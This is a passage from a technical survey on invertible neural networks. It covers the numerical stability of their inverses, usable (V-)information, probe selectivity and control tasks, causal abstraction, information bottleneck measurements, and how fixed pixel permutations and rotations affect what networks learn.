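‖F⁻¹(z + δ) − x‖ = ‖F⁻¹(z + δ) − F⁻¹(z)‖ ≤ L* ‖δ‖.

The reconstruction error is therefore at most L*‖δ‖, where L* is the inverse's Lipschitz constant and δ is the rounding error in the encoding. Computing the inverse adds another rounding error, δ₂, which raises the bound to L*‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖. The bound holds for any disturbance δ, including the error from storing the encoding with fewer digits, as with the rounded language model states in the previous section.

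Behrmann and colleagues collected the constants for the common building blocks:

| Block | Lipschitz constant of the inverse |
|---|---|
| Additive coupling | at most 1 + Lip(t) |
| Affine coupling | no bound that holds for all inputs |
| Invertible residual block | at most 1/(1 − L), where L is the constant of g |
| Neural ODE, which follows a differential equation for time T | at most e^(Lip·T), where Lip is the constant of the equation |

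The residual bound follows from the triangle inequality, which makes the length of F(x) − F(x′) at least (1 − L) times the length of x − x′. An affine layer has no general bound because its output contains the product b · s(a). A small change in a changes this product in proportion to b, which can be arbitrarily large. The inverse has no general bound for the same reason.

When blocks are stacked, their bounds multiply. With L = 0.8, one residual block can amplify an error by a factor of at most 5, but the bound for ten blocks is almost 10 million. Real networks usually stay far below these bounds, and Behrmann and colleagues use the bounds to compare designs rather than to predict errors.

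### A number lost in nine blocks

Behrmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with an affine coupling block on two numbers. The block leaves x1 unchanged and replaces x2 with 0.1 · x2 + 0.123456789. They apply it repeatedly, starting from the input (1, 1).

Repeating the block pulls x2 towards the number that it leaves unchanged, 0.123456789/0.9 ≈ 0.1372. After k blocks,

x2 ≈ 0.1372 + 0.8628 × 10⁻ᵏ.

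Only the second term depends on the original value, and it shrinks tenfold with every block. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 0.137 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The second term is nearly six times this spacing after seven blocks, about 0.6 times after eight, and only 0.06 times after nine, by which point rounding has wiped out the input. In double precision (64 bits), the spacing there is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, and rounding wipes out the input at 17 blocks.

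The inverse of each block subtracts 0.123456789 and then multiplies by 10, so it also multiplies any existing error by 10. A rounding error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ can grow to 0.075 after seven blocks and 0.75 after eight. In exact arithmetic, the map is bijective at any depth.

An additive block with the same shift doesn't have this problem. After 100 blocks, x2 is about 13.3, and the rounding errors from all the additions and subtractions total less than 0.0001.

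### Glow and Residual Flow on unfamiliar data

Trained networks can fail in the same way. A normalising flow, such as the one Theisen and colleagues used to compute the Bayes error, is an invertible network trained to turn data into a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Behrmann and colleagues encoded and then decoded images with two flows trained on CIFAR-10. They used Glow, which is built from affine coupling layers, and Residual Flow, which is built from invertible residual blocks. They also tested the flows on data they had not been trained on, using 10,000 samples from each of seven other sources, including three kinds of random noise.

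| Data | Glow: infinite error | Glow: mean error of the rest | Residual Flow: infinite error | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0% | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0% | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0% | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0% | 0.029 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.017 |
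| Gaussian noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.0072 |
| Random ±1 noise | 100% | – | 0% | 0.0019 |

Glow restored familiar images almost perfectly but failed on all the noise and on a quarter or more of the images from three other collections. Residual Flow never failed, but on CIFAR-10 its error was about 460 times Glow's. One likely reason is that it computes its inverse by iteration and stops before the answer is exact.

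Inversion can also fail on inputs close to the training data. Pixel values are whole numbers, and flows usually add a little noise to fill the gaps between them. Behrmann and colleagues searched within the range of this noise around a training image and found inputs that a Glow-type model trained on photographs of faces couldn't restore.

i-RevNet uses additive coupling, and it restored noise about as well as photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues measured an average relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on ImageNet's validation images and 5 × 10⁻⁶ on uniform noise. Larger disturbances would still be a problem. At a typical image, they computed how strongly the network responds to small changes in each direction. Of roughly 150,000 directions, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total squared response and 10,000 for 97%. The network shrinks most of the others relative to these, so an error there grows on the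 way back.

### Remedies and what they cost

You can't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether its inverse works. Behrmann and colleagues trained affine coupling networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, and compared ordinary training with two remedies. The last column gives their measurements of how strongly the inverse can amplify a small error in the worst direction.

| Affine network | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error | Worst amplification by the inverse |
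|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.07% | infinite | about 500 billion |
| With a finite-difference penalty | 89.47% | 0.00096 | about 10 |
| With a small flow loss | 89.71% | 0.0013 | about 29 |

The finite-difference penalty moves an input slightly in a random direction, measures how far the output moves, and adds this to the loss. It does the same for the inverse. With this penalty, training took 1.26 times as long and accuracy did not fall. The other remedy adds the training objective of normalising flows to the loss, with a tiny weight. This objective contains the sum of the logarithms of the network's stretching factors, which drops steeply when any factor approaches 0, so training keeps the network from flattening any direction completely. Both remedies act only around the training data.

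Stability on all inputs requires changing the network's design. If the scales of an affine layer are restricted to between 0.5 and 1, dividing by them at most doubles an error. This helped in a two-dimensional test, but the network still became unstable far from its training data. Additive layers have a global bound on how much they amplify errors, which designers can tighten by limiting the Lipschitz constant of t. Residual Flow was stable everywhere in the same test, but its iterative inverse is too slow for saving memory during training. Limiting Lipschitz constants also restricts which functions a network can represent.

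Additive layers can avoid rounding errors. If a and b are whole numbers and the layer rounds t(a) to a whole number before adding it to b, subtracting the same number restores b exactly. Later changes to the encoding can still cause errors in the recovered b, because t(a) changes when a does.

### Invertible image generators in 2026

Normalising flows can also generate pictures, by drawing random numbers and running the inverse. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, present iTARFlow, which uses transformers for this. It cuts an image into patches x₁, x₂ and so on, and each layer computes

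zₙ = (xₙ − μₙ)/σₙ,

where the shift μₙ and the scale σₙ depend only on the patches before xₙ. The inverse is xₙ = μₙ + σₙzₙ. It recovers the patches in order, because by the time it reaches xₙ it already has everything it needs to compute μₙ and σₙ.

The researchers measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. On ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, iTARFlow scored 1.68, against 2.66 for its predecessor TARFlow and 1.55 for the best diffusion model in the comparison. The gap was wider at 256 × 256 pixels, where iTARFlow scored 3.32 and the best diffusion model that also worked directly on pixels scored 1.38.

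Training a flow on clean images is unstable, partly because real images fill only a thin part of pixel space and the loss can fall without limit as the flow concentrates probability there. Chen and colleagues therefore train on noisy images. iTARFlow first generates a noisy image, then removes the noise in separate steps. The flow's guarantee of an exact inverse doesn't cover these denoising steps.

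In *Normalizing Flow Maps*, Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) found that an iTARFlow trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, without added noise, stayed invertible, but its FID worsened from 6.55 to 40.83. They proposed flows that learn to move between noise levels and trained them in two ways. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, a model trained by matching individual points reached an FID of 3.60 but was not numerically invertible. A model trained by matching whole distributions stayed invertible and reached 4.59, slightly better than the 4.89 of an iTARFlow of similar size. The point-matching model needed a changing noise level during training and 64-bit arithmetic afterwards to stay invertible.

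Rounding is less of a problem for flows on smaller data. *FloDR* (2026) uses a flow to draw two-dimensional maps of datasets. Encoding and decoding the data in single precision gave a median relative error between 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the worst point's error was 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. In double precision, the error stayed below 10⁻¹⁴. But a position on the map fixes only two of the flow's outputs, and the inverse amplifies values of the other outputs that no training point has. To decode a position, the method therefore starts from the average of the 15 nearest training points and adjusts it until it maps to that position.

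## How much of the information a limited decoder can use

The Bayes error and the mutual information with the label are the same for every lossless encoding, however hard it is to read. Xu and colleagues define predictive V-information, or usable information, which depends on how hard the encoding is to read because it counts only the information that a chosen family of decoders, V, can extract from it.

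### Predictive V-information

The measure scores decoders by their log loss. A decoder gives a probability to every possible label, and its loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. The loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for ½ and 3 bits for ⅛, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The family V could contain all linear decoders, for example, or all networks of a certain size. Write f[z] for the probabilities that decoder f gives after seeing the encoding z, and f[∅] for those it gives without seeing anything. Then

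H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](y) that decoders in V can approach,

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that decoders in V can approach,

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

V-information is thus the drop in the best achievable loss when the decoders are given the encoding. It is never negative because, by definition, V's decoders must be able to ignore their input. Neural networks meet this condition, since setting their input weights to 0 makes them ignore the input.

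If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. Let p(y | z) be the true probability of label y given the encoding z. The average loss of f at z is

Σ p(y | z) log₂ (1 / f[z](y)) = H(Y | z) + KL(p(· | z) ‖ f[z]).

Here H(Y | z) is the uncertainty about the label left after seeing z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the extra expected log loss from using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when f[z] gives the true probabilities. An unrestricted family contains a decoder that gives the true probabilities for every z, so H_V(Y | Z) = H(Y | Z). By the same argument H_V(Y | ∅) = H(Y), and the difference H(Y) − H(Y | Z) is the mutual information.

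For a smaller family, the data processing inequality fails because processing can raise the V-information by doing work that the decoders in V can't, such as decrypting a file before an ordinary classifier reads it. V-information is also asymmetric. If a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, its input contains far more usable information about its output than its output does about its input.

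### The XOR example in bits

Let V be the set of linear decoders. Each computes a score s, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The four XOR points are equally likely and two have label 1, so the best decoder without any input gives each label probability ½ and has a log loss of 1 bit.

Seeing (x1, x2) doesn't help a linear decoder. The margin m of a point is s if its label is 1 and −s if its label is 0, so the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−m)). Because s is a weighted sum plus a constant, s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(1, 0) + s(0, 1), and the four margins add up to 0. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit, the same as guessing.

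A linear decoder given (x1, x2, x1x2) can compute s = k(x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 − ½), which gives every point a margin of k/2. The loss is about 0.01 bits at k = 10 and approaches 0 as k grows.

| Decoder family | V-information from (x1, x2) | V-information from (x1, x2, x1x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One hidden layer with two ReLU units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unrestricted (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

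Accuracy can be above chance even when the V-information is zero bits. A linear decoder that answers 1 when x1 + x2 is above ½ labels three of the four points correctly. But the four margins add up to 0, so its negative margin on (1, 1) is as large as its positive margins on the other three points combined, and this raises the log loss. Accuracy and V-information can therefore rank encodings differently.

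A lossless encoding can also destroy usable information. Suppose the label is x1, which a linear decoder reads from (x1, x2) without error. The encoder that sends (x1, x2) to (x1 XOR x2, x2) is injective on the four points, but the label is now the XOR of the two new coordinates, so the linear V-information falls from 1 bit to 0.

### What extra dimensions add

Cover's theorem, which gave the lower bound on the width of injective ReLU layers, also shows why higher-dimensional encodings tend to help linear decoders. Take N points without special alignments, such as three on one line in the plane, and a linear decoder with d adjustable numbers, counting the constant. There are 2^N ways to label the points 0 or 1, and the decoder can produce

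2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four XOR inputs, d is 3 and the formula gives 14 of the 16 labelings. The two missing ones are XOR and its opposite. With the third coordinate d is 4, and the decoder can produce all 16.

For larger datasets, the fraction of labelings a linear decoder can produce rises abruptly as it gets more adjustable numbers. For 100 points, a decoder with 25 adjustable numbers can produce fewer than one in a million of the possible labelings. A decoder with 50 can produce exactly half, and one with 75 can produce all but fewer than one in a million. A decoder with 100 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit to the training points is no evidence that it will label new examples correctly.

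The theorem applies only to points without special alignments, which a linear encoder can't produce. If the encoder multiplies its input z by a matrix A, a linear decoder computes w · (Az) = (Aᵀw) · z, a weighted sum of the original coordinates. Padding an image with zeros, or passing it through a fully connected layer without a ReLU, therefore adds nothing that a linear decoder can use.

The extra coordinates also have to suit the label. Suppose the input is three bits and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If we append all the products of two bits, a linear decoder can still use 0 bits of information about the label, because the margins of the eight points still add up to 0. If we also append x1x2x3, it can use the full bit.

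An encoder that doesn't know the label in advance can compute many random nonlinear functions of the input, called random features, and let a linear decoder combine them. A typical one is ReLU(w · x + b), with random weights w and a random bias b. Appending one such unit to (x1, x2) is enough for a linear decoder to solve XOR if the unit is active at some of the four points and inactive at others. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals x1x2 on all four. Larger problems can take far more features, since an MNIST digit has 306,936 products of two different pixels alone.

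Training can find useful features more efficiently. In *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to guess how far a photograph from CIFAR-10 had been rotated, without showing it the ten category labels. A linear decoder on the network's outputs then identified the category more than 60% of the time, compared with 34% for a network with random weights. They attribute the improvement to the fact that recognising an object makes it easier to tell which way up it should be. Their theory uses mutual information, but they extend it to V-information because extracting features can increase V-information and cannot increase mutual information.

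### Estimating usable information from samples

To estimate V-information, one trains a decoder from V on example pairs and another that sees no input, then subtracts the first decoder's loss from the second's. Mutual information is much harder to estimate in high dimensions, because one must search over all possible decoders.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when V is limited. Suppose the logarithm of every probability the decoders give lies between −B and B. With N examples, the estimate is then within

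4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is loose for small samples. If B is 5, the second term alone is about 0.39 bits for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, and about 0.04 bits for a million.

In one experiment, they made 20-frame videos in which two handwritten digits move by fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so they couldn't use it to tell which frames are neighbours. But a neural network trained to predict images does better with a nearby frame than with a distant one, and they used its V-information to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

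A result for one family may not hold for another. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained encoders to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, from one family of neural networks. The encoders usually succeeded, but other families recovered more of the attribute from the same encodings.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) uses large language models as decoders and more than six million product listings from the online marketplace Etsy as inputs. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each product, and the researchers measured how much information about this decision Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could use from the listing's text. The amount rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A human study of the same listings found little or no change in the information that people could use. The researchers caution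 that there is no guarantee that training found the best decoder in such a large family.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses the layers of a language model to judge how far to trust its answers. At each layer, it compares the model's uncertainty about the answer with and without the question, then adds up the differences. This usable information can rise from one layer to the next and then fall, whereas mutual information with the question can only fall or stay the same.

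### Probes and control tasks

To learn what a network represents, researchers train a small decoder, called a probe, on its hidden states to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding, so the probe's success might reflect its own learning more than what the network represents.

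Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising a label for each word. The task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in newspaper sentences encoded by ELMo, a 2018 language model.

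| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly all the random labels. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by randomly switching off inputs and units during training, didn't reliably make them more selective.

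Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the real task with ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than with its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer has a small lead in accuracy because word identity is easier to read from it. Control accuracy also depends on the encoding as well as the probe, since the linear probe's control accuracy was about 65% on the second layer and 71% on the first.

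*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. Its probing method, which prompts a language model to name the part of speech, reached 74.48% on a control task, so by that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that the encoding may help with the control task even though the labels are random.

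### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the search for simple probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a hidden state Z and a property Y. Any probe's average log loss is at least H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the property that remains once the hidden state is known, so subtracting the loss from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. On this view, there is no distinction between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer.

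They then show that the quantity is uninteresting. If the text encoder BERT never gives two sentences the same states, the states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of BERT.

They also object to penalising memorisation, since people have to memorise words to know a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training.

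Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence, in 11 languages. In English, parts of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty, and the best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the 11 languages. In Turkish it left 0.36 bits, while fastText left 0.23. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its state determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. With a finite training set, however, a probe may not learn that conversion. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract. They note a lack of attempts to do so, with the paper by Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

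V-information accommodates both positions. With an unrestricted V, it gives the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues estimate, and with a linear V, it measures what a linear probe can use. The right choice of V depends on the purpose, such as measuring what the network's next layer could read or what an attacker could.

Other proposals account for the difficulty of learning. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the encodings, which penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated set of weights. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) replaces mutual information with a version for an observer with limited data, and processing can also increase this version.

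Limited data can even make a larger family of decoders look worse. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a linear probe with 769 weights predicted the distance of objects in a photograph from a vision network's hidden states with an average error of 87.5 cm, compared with 92 cm for a probe with a hidden layer and 197,000 weights. The larger probe could represent nearly anything the linear one could, so with unlimited data it should have done at least as well. The paper attributes the gap to overfitting.

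*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) applies V-information to a network that generates human movements by removing noise step by step. At each step, the network's last layer produces an estimate of the finished movement. A linear probe on that layer predicted the finished movement's balance better than a direct calculation from the estimate did. This doesn't prove that the layer contains more information than the estimate, because the layer may hold the same information in a form that is easier to read.

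Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning into another run will make the model solve a task. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

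### What unrestricted maps can read into a network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Causal abstraction is meant to avoid this by changing the network's hidden state and checking how its output changes. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be following, with an intermediate variable. They apply an invertible function φ to the hidden state, replace the part that is supposed to hold the variable with the same part computed from another input, undo φ and let the network continue. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which it does.

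Most researchers require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the method can match any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer is injective on them.
3. From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
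5. The network solves the task.

The network contributes little more than a lossless copy of its input. Because it is injective, its hidden state determines the input, so a sufficiently complicated φ can compute any variable the algorithm uses. Under the third assumption, φ's inverse can then give a hidden state that produces the algorithm's output.

In the experiments, φ was a RevNet, the reversible type of network from the previous section. In one task, language models from the Pythia family read a text in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order in which the names appear. With an eight-layer φ, the accuracy was close to perfect throughout the training of a model with 410 million weights, even at the start, when its weights were random. Models with 31 and 70 million weights never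 learned the task, yet the researchers could align the algorithm with them too. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the largest model had finished training.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that φ exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. In another task, one of the proposed algorithms stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the RevNet, and further tests suggest that the RevNet was too small.

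Restricting φ to linear maps may not be the right remedy. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. *Parasite Features* (2026) supports both complaints. Rotations, a narrow kind of linear map, missed meaningful variables in some tasks. A broader class of linear maps found false ones, in one case making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

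### Do networks compress their inputs?

According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a network first learns to fit its training data and then discards information about the input that it doesn't need. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported measuring these two phases and proposed that the second explains why networks generalise. The second phase seems to conflict with the evidence that networks lose little or no information about their input.

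Their network had tanh units and 4,096 equally likely inputs, which amount to 12 bits. Because tanh maps different numbers to different values, for almost all weights every layer has a different state for each input. The mutual information between the input and any hidden layer therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training and cannot show compression. It cannot show compression for continuously varying inputs either, because it is then infinite, as the exact state determines the input to an unlimited number of digits.

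The measured values fell because the researchers divided each unit's output range into 30 equal intervals, or bins, and computed the information from the bins alone. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, illustrate the effect with a single unit that computes tanh(wx) for a normally distributed input x. At w = 1, the outputs fill the bins almost evenly, and the bin gives about 4.9 bits of information about x. As w grows, nearly all outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the information drops towards 1 bit, although the exact output still determines x at every nonzero w. Training usually increases the weights, which causes the apparent compression.

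With ReLU units, which have no upper limit, the binned information kept rising. Saxe and colleagues found the same contrast on MNIST with a different estimator. They also found that some networks generalise without compressing and others compress without generalising. In another example, they describe linear networks that compute the same function but differ in measured information, because the scale of the hidden values changes while the size of the bins or noise stays fixed.

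*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) makes mutual information meaningful by adding random noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, so that the information is finite and can change. With a small amount of noise, an MNIST classifier made 51 errors instead of 50. In some noisy networks, the information fell when the hidden representations of inputs from the same class moved so close together that the noise blurred them. Binning detects the same clustering in networks without noise.

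When the researchers constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, the compression disappeared and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%, so compression isn't necessary for generalisation. They also tested an MNIST classifier without noise, recording only whether each hidden unit's output was positive. Almost all of the 10,000 images still had a unique code in every layer, despite max pooling.

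The results still depend on the choice of estimator. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the bins or the noise to each layer's activity and reports compression even in networks whose units don't level off as tanh does. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) reports that measured information about the input falls across the blocks of a transformer, with a rise in the middle. If different prompts almost surely have different states, the true mutual information doesn't fall. The measured decline may still matter for reconstructing the prompt, because a decoder that works with noisy or rounded states faces a limit much like the estimator's.

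## Why some lossless encodings stop a network from generalising

Usable information depends on the best decoder in a family, but training may not find that decoder. Suppose an encoder multiplies every input x by an invertible matrix M. If a fully connected network with first-layer weights W classifies the originals well, the same network with first-layer weights WM⁻¹ classifies the encodings equally well, because WM⁻¹Mx = Wx. The encoding therefore leaves the usable information for this family unchanged. Yet for some choices of M, gradient descent on the encodings produces a network that does no better than chance on new examples. Many weights fit the training data, and the architecture, starting weights and optimiser together determine which ones training reaches, a built-in preference called inductive bias.

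### One fixed shuffle of the pixels

A simple test is to pick one random order for the pixels of an image and rearrange every image in the dataset in that order. The result looks like noise, but anyone who knows the order can restore the images exactly. (If every image had its own unrecorded order, only the collection of pixel values would survive.)

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, tried this on a convolutional network and on a fully connected network made of the convolutional network's last layers. The table gives each network's best test accuracy.

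| Dataset | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The shuffle made almost no difference to the fully connected network. The convolutional network lost accuracy on every dataset and ended up slightly below the fully connected one, even though both end in the same layers. A convolution applies one small filter, here 3 by 3 pixels, at every position. This suits photographs because neighbouring pixels are related and an edge looks much the same anywhere in the image. After the shuffle, the filter covers nine unrelated pixels at each position. The network still did far better than guessing, because images of the same class resemble each other pixel by pixel even after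 the shuffle.

Convolutional networks lose slightly less accuracy on shuffled images when their filters cover a wider area. Ivan replaced the convolutional layers with two whose filters skip over pixels, which widens the area each filter covers, and accuracy on shuffled CIFAR-10 rose to 62%.

### Newer architectures

Later image networks have weaker built-in assumptions about space, but many still cut the picture into patches and process every patch with the same weights. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network that does this with only fully connected layers. It reports that shuffling all the pixels reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a convolutional ResNet.

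Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, ran a similar test on a vision transformer, which turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a token. They swapped random pairs of pixels, using the same swaps for every image, and trained the model on ImageNet. With 10,000 swaps, which move about 40% of the pixels, accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 80.5%. With 25,000 swaps, which move nearly all of them, it fell to 57.6%.

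The patches cause this weakness. Nguyen and colleagues also trained transformers that treat every pixel as its own token and learn a vector for each position from scratch. A fixed shuffle of the pixels only changes how the positions are numbered, so on average it can't affect how such a network trains. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, one of these networks reached 86.4% accuracy, against 83.7% for a network of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels. Pixel tokens need much more computation, because attention compares every token with every other, and an ordinary ImageNet picture has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches.

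A patch transformer can also generalise on shuffled images if the shuffle leaves its patches whole. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (2022), a transformer with 2 by 2 patches did equally well on original and shuffled CIFAR-100 images when the shuffled blocks were at least as large as its patches. Two convolutional networks were very sensitive to the same shuffles.

Networks can also learn to reverse the shuffle from pairs of original and shuffled images. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) trained networks to restore images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 after one fixed permutation. Someone with such pairs hardly needs a network, since they can match each position in the shuffled images to the original position that always has the same value.

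### Which encodings make no difference to training

The results for fully connected networks follow from a symmetry. A learner, meaning an architecture together with its training procedure, is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to every training and test input does not change the distribution of the learner's predictions. The predictions have a distribution because the starting weights are random.

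Gradient descent on a fully connected network is invariant to rotations of its inputs. Let U be a rotation matrix, so that UᵀU is the identity. One network trains on the original inputs x and starts with first-layer weights W. Another trains on the rotated inputs Ux and starts with first-layer weights WUᵀ and the same later layers. Both first layers give the same outputs, since WUᵀUx = Wx. The gradient for the first network's W is GXᵀ, where the columns of X are the training inputs and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's outputs. The second network's gradient is GXᵀUᵀ, so after each step its first-layer weights are still the first network's times Uᵀ, and the two networks always make the same predictions. If the starting weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and equal variance, W and WUᵀ are equally likely, so rotating the inputs changes nothing on average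 over the starting weights.

The same argument covers reflections and permutations, which also preserve lengths and angles. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, list the symmetries of other training methods for fully connected networks:

| Training method | Starting weights of the first layer | Encodings that change nothing |
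|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | independent normal draws | rotations, reflections, permutations |
| Adam, AdaGrad | independent draws from one distribution | permutations |
| Newton's method | all zero | every invertible linear map |

Ivan used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A permutation only changes which weight belongs to which pixel, but a rotation mixes the pixels, so Adam can behave differently.

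DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show that a small rotation of the data can make a network trained with Adam generalise worse. In their example, one class forms two clusters in the plane and the other forms one, so the best boundary between them is bent. A small ReLU network learns a bent boundary with Adam and a straight one with gradient descent. After a rotation of π/32 radians, less than six degrees, Adam also learns a straight boundary, and a worse one than gradient descent does. The proof uses a simplified version of Adam that takes only the sign of each gradient, but their experiments with Adam itself gave the same result. They also found that choosing new coordinates for the weights before training, based on the gradients, can remedy the problem.

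### Learning from inner products alone

In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) use the rotation symmetry to work out exactly what such a network can learn from. Let X have a column for each of n examples and a row for each of d features. The matrix K = XᵀX contains the inner product of every pair of examples.

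The first layer computes Z = WX, and a step of gradient descent changes its weights by

W → W − ηG X_trainᵀ,

where η is the step size. Multiplying both sides by the training inputs, and then by the test inputs, shows how the first layer's outputs change:

Z_train → Z_train − ηG K_train

Z_test → Z_test − ηG K_train×test

K_train contains the inner products among training examples, and K_train×test those between training and test examples. The later layers receive only Z, so their updates, and G itself, depend on the inputs only through Z. If the starting weights are isotropic, meaning that rotations don't change their distribution, the distribution of Z's random starting value also depends only on K, because two datasets with the same inner products differ only by a rotation or reflection.

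The predictions therefore depend on the inputs only through K, for any loss function and any architecture after the first layer. A rotation leaves K unchanged, since (UX)ᵀ(UX) = XᵀX. Other invertible linear maps generally change K, and some remove all the useful information from it.

### Whitening

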